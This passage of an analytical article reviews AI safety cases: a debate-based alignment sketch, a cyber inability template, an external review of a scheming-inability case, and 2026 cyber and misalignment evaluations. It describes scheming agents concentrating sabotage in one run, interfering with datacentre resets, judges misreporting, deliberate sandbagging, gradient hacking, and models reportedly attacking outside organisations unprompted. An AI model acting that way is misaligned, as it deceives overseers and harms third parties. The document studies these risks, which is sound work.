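An agent that was honest in training may behave differently once deployed. To support the third claim, the company keeps running debates on the agent's answers and actions during deployment and regularly retrains the agent on the results. A separate checker model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

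Some errors will still get through. The fourth claim is that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues treat each error as a deliberate step towards sabotage. The developer then has to estimate Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome.

If the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run and ε is 0.5%, the company should expect about 10 bad actions, so Z has to be clearly higher than 10. If errors happen independently and Z is 11, the agent has about a 42% chance of reaching it in a run. If Z is 20, the chance is about 1 in 300 per run, but the chance of reaching it at least once in 100 runs is more than a quarter. If Z is 30, the chance is less than one in a million per run.

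But a scheming agent's errors would not be independent. An average error rate of 0.5% over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions, and the agent could take them all in one run. The limit therefore has to hold within each run. The runs must also stay separate, or the agent could spread its sabotage across several of them. Resetting the datacentre helps, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because each can predict the others' reasoning from its own.

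A model can commit sabotage without making any false statements. In the April 2025 talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described a model whose answers all look reasonable while it steers researchers away from a promising direction. Debate about whether each answer is true might not catch this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) similarly argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can reach correct verdicts while pursuing some other aim through its choice of arguments.

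The sketch works through only research sabotage. It leaves the developer to show that the agent could not send out malicious code or escape from the datacentre. In high-stakes settings, where a single action could be disastrous, the fourth claim is false by definition, and the third fails because retraining would come too late. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect this to apply to the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope a developer could use earlier systems, under careful conditions, for the alignment research that the later ones will require.

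### The sketch beside the template

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say they follow Goemans and colleagues in using CAE. Substitution is also central to both arguments. The template uses hacking exercises in place of real attacks, and the sketch uses M in place of a direct check on the agent's answers. In both cases the developer has to argue that the substitute is close enough to what it replaces.

The template and the sketch differ most in their evidence. The template relies on test results that a developer could have collected in 2024. The sketch relies mainly on theory about training, much of which did not exist when it came out, so nobody could have filled it in for a real system. Pfau explained in his talk that AISI's alignment team wanted to use the sketch to divide alignment into smaller research problems and then fund many attempts at each. For example, the sketch identified an assumption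 about stability, and later papers defined it correctly and showed how hard it would be to avoid.

The two papers also differ in how they deal with a model that holds back. Against sandbagging, Goemans and colleagues relied mainly on fine-tuning the model with successful solutions. Debate can't use this method, because it is meant to train models on questions for which nobody has the solutions. The model instead learns from the strategies it tries, so it can hold back by choosing not to try some of them.

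The simulated judge in the sketch could scheme too, and misreport what a human would decide, perhaps to help the agent. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge is capable of the deception and planning this would take. If it is not, the developer has an inability argument for the judge, much like the template's argument about hacking. They leave open whether this would work for a sufficiently capable judge. A scheming judge would have good reason to fail the test on purpose, so the developer would again face the template's problems with elicitation and sandbagging, in a model where sandbagging is the main concern.

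The sketch contains a second inability claim, with less support. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues assume that their agent cannot manipulate its own training by exploiting what it knows about how the training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. They assume this because the agent is not extremely superhuman, and they propose no test.

### The people behind the papers

The papers have many authors in common.

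| Paper | Authors who also wrote the cyber template | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's governance paper, October 2024 | Buhl, Schuett | Sett, Koessler, Anderljung |
| Control sketch, January 2025 | Korbak, Hilton, Irving | Clymer, Shlegeris |
| AISI's paper on using safety cases, 2025 | Hilton, Buhl, Korbak, Irving | None |
| Debate sketch, May 2025 | Buhl, Hilton, Irving | Pfau |
| Prover-estimator debate, version of July 2026 | Irving | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras, Chen, Li, Xun |

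Goemans wrote none of the other papers in the series. Buhl links the two institutions most directly, having co-written the governance paper and listed both AISI and GovAI as affiliations on the debate sketch. Clymer, whose four kinds of argument set the order of the series, co-wrote the control sketch.

This overlap helps explain why the papers fit together so well, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence that the approach is right. Irving, for example, co-wrote both the debate sketch and the protocol it would rely on.

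Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that the institute started a Safety Case Team in 2024 and later split it into several teams, because the work depends on how far off a risk is. For misuse that is already possible, AISI can attack the defences companies have in place. When it began its control research, no developer had such defences, so its researchers had to simulate them. Irving calls alignment "subtler still".

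## The inability argument under test, 2025 and 2026

Goemans and colleagues suggested giving each claim in a safety case a probability, but did not do this themselves. Three months later, in February 2025, Barrett, Fox and four other researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce took up the suggestion in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and challenging safety cases, to part of the cyber template.

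### How sure a developer has to be of each step

Barrett and colleagues distinguish a claim from the confidence someone can place in it. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts come true 19 times out of 20, listeners can have 95% confidence in this one. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a similar figure for the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

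Their fragment of the template has seven components, and all seven have to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each, whichever of two methods it uses:

- With the product method, the developer multiplies the probabilities together: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952.
- With the sum-of-doubts method, the developer adds up the doubt that remains about each component: 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, which leaves 95.1%.

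Multiplying the confidence levels gives the right answer only if the components fail independently. Adding the doubts always gives a cautious answer, because the chance that at least one component fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The gap between the two results grows as the argument gets longer. With 50 components at 99.3% each, multiplying gives about 70% and adding gives 65%. The developer would need about 99.9% confidence in each component to get back to 95%.

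A 99.3% figure means being wrong about once in 140 times. It is hard to see how a developer could be this sure that a set of hacking exercises reflects real attacks, or that its testers brought out everything a model can do. Barrett and colleagues also expect such figures to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future.

They caution that the result applies to independent claims that must all be true. Separate arguments for the same claim could do better. If a developer has two unrelated arguments and is 80% confident in each, the chance that at least one holds is 96%. The template gets little benefit from this because its human uplift study and its automated evaluation cover different ways of using the model, and the model has to fall short in both. Each extra test adds another claim that has to be true.

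The developer also needs a source for the probabilities. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them after seeing each other's answers. Barrett and colleagues used language models as the panel, so that outsiders could check the estimates by rerunning the exercise and reading the reasoning. Repeatable estimates can still be wrong, however, and models trained on similar data may share the same mistakes.

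The standards ISO 26262 and DO-178C set how much assurance work car makers and aircraft software companies must do for a given level of risk. AI developers have no such standard and must decide for themselves when to stop. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence in a safety case, but thought the attempt improved the case. For example, a developer can decide which defeaters to investigate first by asking how much each would lower its confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. Barrett and colleagues also recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws.

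### A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Barrett was later the corresponding author of a review that did this for a real model. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, came out in April 2026. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond clarifying the top claim at the start and inviting comments on a draft at the end.

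The DeepMind argument has two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the setting it operates in. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The evidence for the second branch comes from proxy tasks, as in the cyber template.

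Because lacking either ability would be enough, the argument gains some of the strength that Barrett and colleagues hoped for from separate lines of evidence. But this strengthens only the claim that at least one ability is missing. If a developer were 96% sure of that claim and only 70% sure that a model needs both abilities, the whole argument would support about 67% confidence.

The reviewers focused on the claim that a model needs both. Phuong and colleagues had reasoned that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm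 Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code.

Knight's loss was below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how well overseers would catch deliberate sabotage. Still, the CrowdStrike outage is a direct counterexample to the premise as DeepMind stated it. The reviewers also found that the literature DeepMind cited on situational awareness supported only the weaker claim that this ability comes in degrees and matters for safety.

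They had to write their own definition of severe harm because the safety case did not contain one. Their version covers an incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Other basic facts were missing too:

- The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case when deciding to release the model or had written it purely as research.
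- The "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, memory and guardrails.
- "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- The case did not make clear whether it covered harm from honest mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming.

The reviewers nevertheless called the case's evaluations thoughtful, commended Google DeepMind for making them public, and found the argument more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They also valued that the top claim clearly avoided the harder problem of proving that the model was aligned.

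Most of the problems they found were in the higher-level claims that the tests are meant to support. The cyber template could have the same problems, because it doesn't define "unacceptable" risk and relies on the developer to describe the deployment. A developer could therefore run every test well and still produce a safety case that nobody outside the company can judge.

An inability case for a real model can also stop being valid as the model improves, so it needs criteria for when that has happened. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, which means the developer is working to strengthen abilities the model is supposed to lack. They wanted the case to include the criteria, based on observed behaviour, that would make it invalid. Hacking poses the same problem, because a model that gets better at finding bugs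 for programmers also becomes better at finding them for attackers.

### The criticism from safety engineering

In March 2026 Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at York, criticised much more than the template's branch on novel attacks. They objected that AI researchers had borrowed the safety case from other industries without the practices that make it work there.

In those industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. They can call an aircraft safe because of design decisions they made during development, and tests such as those for bird strikes are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues write that AI researchers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. If the field keeps none of the original methods, it loses the reason for adopting safety cases,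 which was their record in other industries.

This criticism applies especially to the cyber template, which consists mostly of tests on a finished model. Feakins and colleagues list it among the papers that cover little about development, though they acknowledge that it alludes to the rest of a model's life cycle. The template does call for the developer to monitor the model after release and revise the case. The criticism applies less to the debate sketch, because much of its argument is about how the company trains the agent.

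A defender of the template could fairly object to the comparison with aircraft. Engineers choose the thickness of a turbine blade, but AI developers find out what a model can do after training it, so they have to rely more on tests. That does not justify leaving training out of the argument. Feakins and colleagues mention changing how a model is trained to limit its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that had done something similar for hacking would have a reason, besides the scores themselves, to expect low scores.

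Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Hilton and colleagues' 2025 paper on using safety cases, which they read as implying that a company's culture matters only in arguments about weak systems. They think culture matters more as systems grow stronger and harder to understand. They also defend safety cases against the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who had argued that the method has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

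### The cyber results of 2026

Goemans and colleagues required their claim about conventional attacks to hold "even absent safeguards". By the end of 2026, AISI's own tests had made that claim untenable for the strongest models.

The tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Goemans and colleagues had warned that scores on separate exercises could miss what a model can do by combining skills, which a range tests. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among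 strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI had already seen progress speed up. It tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to every 4.7 months in February 2026. The revised rate means a nearly sixfold increase over a year, compared with less than threefold at the earlier rate. A developer that had based its safety margin on the November estimate would have set it much too small.

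AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a route by itself. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results that AISI published on 1 December:

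| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Besides using existing tools, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

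Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a protected company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The lack of defenders and the extra access are good reasons to doubt that the models would do as well against an alert security team. Switching off the safeguards does not weaken the result here, because an inability argument has to hold without them.

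Zero Energy also differs from the template's worked example, in which a data analyst attacks a water company. AISI's specialists set up the runs, and the analyst might struggle to do the same. But her $1,000 would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, so cost would not stop her. The template requires the developer to show that the model could not help her enough to matter, and that seems hard to show for a model with these results.

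OpenAI reached a similar view through its own safety framework. The framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this standard. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch, and AISI said its results supported the rating for both models.

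An outside test was less conclusive on that point. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Whether GPT-6 Astra deserves the Critical rating therefore depends partly on how well protected a target must be for an attack on it to count. The template's threshold is much lower, because a developer using it starts with the easiest attacks that would pose an unacceptable risk.

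### Which models can still use the template

The Astra models now need an argument from safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues called a control argument. OpenAI already argues this way in its published account of GPT-6 Astra, citing internal and external jailbreak testing, monitoring, and stricter refusals for users it considers high-risk. It also reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, so the argument cannot rest on refusals alone.

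GPT-5.6 Sol probably needs safeguards too. It failed Zero Energy every time, but failing the hardest range is weak evidence that a model cannot help with the easiest attacks. In Irregular's individual challenges, Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. These scores do not settle the matter, because the challenges are not the template's and Irregular's figures do not include a score for a cybersecurity apprentice. OpenAI had rated Sol "High", one level below "Critical". Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are no better candidates for an inability argument, since both completed attack simulations from start to finish.

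The template therefore remains a reasonable argument only for smaller, older or more specialised models that score well below the apprentice when testers make a serious effort, provided the developer allows for better tools after release. It matters most for models with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. A developer that cannot show inability then has little other basis for arguing that the model is safe. If a developer planned to publish the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, neither the template nor OpenAI's safeguards would support the decision.

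The template would also need a new kind of threat actor, because it assumes that a human directs each attack. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, during internal tests, three of its models had carried out cyberattacks on outside organisations without a human attacker directing them.

### Inability and misalignment

After those incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models inside an organisation from "very low" to "low", as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives this estimate and supports it with eight main claims. The first is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or the ability to misbehave without the company's oversight catching it. Other claims depend on this one, because a lack of detected misbehaviour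 is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it.

METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but removed nothing.

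So the inability argument was still useful for misalignment in the same year that it stopped working for cyber misuse. A criminal can profit from a model that succeeds once in several attempts, while a misaligned model inside a company may have to avoid detection over many actions to do catastrophic damage. A model can therefore be capable enough to help the criminal but too unreliable to cause that damage.

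But the evidence for this kind of inability is getting harder to collect. An inability argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish one. It had to rely on judgement instead, and concluded that the model was still unlikely to be able to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on weaknesses it had seen, such as poor choices about which results to prioritise, and partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

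By November, METR was less comfortable about automated AI research. Anthropic's warning threshold is progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up, and the company said its July models had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
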